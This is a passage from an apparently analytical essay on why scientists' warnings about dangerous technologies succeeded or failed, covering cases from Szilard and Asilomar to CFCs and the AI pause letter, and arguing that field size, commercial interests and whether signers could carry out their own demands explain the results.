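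An early warning can also achieve its immediate aim without changing the outcome. Katja Grace studied both Szilard and Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. She thinks Szilard's campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons. His and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

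At Asilomar, too, the scientists' success is hard to separate from their luck. Grace found that the weakened *E. coli* they relied on for safety was hardier than they believed. She also pointed out that if a truly catastrophic germ would otherwise escape about once a month, precautions that halved the chance of escape would delay the disaster by only about another month. The most lasting benefit may have been that biochemists learned to run safer laboratories, which few people were aiming for.

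The number of people doing the work explains the results better than timing does. The 1974 moratorium and the halt to work on mirror bacteria both happened in small fields. Many scientists could use CRISPR, and one of them made edited babies despite the appeals against it. Nuclear physics was also a small field, but its scientists failed in 1945 and 1949 because governments controlled the bombs.

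Money also mattered. The climate and AI warnings threatened enormous industries and produced the least restraint relative to what scientists asked for. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames much of the opposition to precaution on interests that expect short-term costs, and on scientists who demand very strong evidence of harm. Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products ended political interest in banning recombinant DNA research. But companies don't always resist. Biotechnology firms voluntarily followed the government's safety guidelines, and DuPont gave up CFCs once it expected to profit from the substitutes.

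A specific demand makes it easier to tell whether a warning worked, but it doesn't make people comply. The Franck committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, and the AI pause letter specified how long the pause should last and which systems it should cover, but neither demand was met. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked governments to renounce war. None did, but the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences.

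The results fit best with whether the signers could carry out the demand themselves. Molecular biologists could postpone their own experiments, the people who had planned mirror bacteria could drop the idea, and the German physicists of 1957 could refuse to build a bomb. When scientists needed governments to act, they usually had to wait for an event that frightened other people too. The test ban followed the Bravo test and the Cuban missile crisis, the ozone treaty followed the discovery of the hole, and the pause in gain-of-function funding followed the accidents of 2014. There are exceptions in both directions. Frédéric Joliot refused to keep his neutron results secret in 1939, although he could have, and the US government banned most CFC sprays before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

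This explanation may partly reverse cause and effect, because people who must follow their own demand have a reason to keep it small. Grace notes that Berg's group limited the list of experiments in its moratorium partly so that other biologists would accept it. A longer list might have covered more of the danger, but fewer laboratories would have stopped work.
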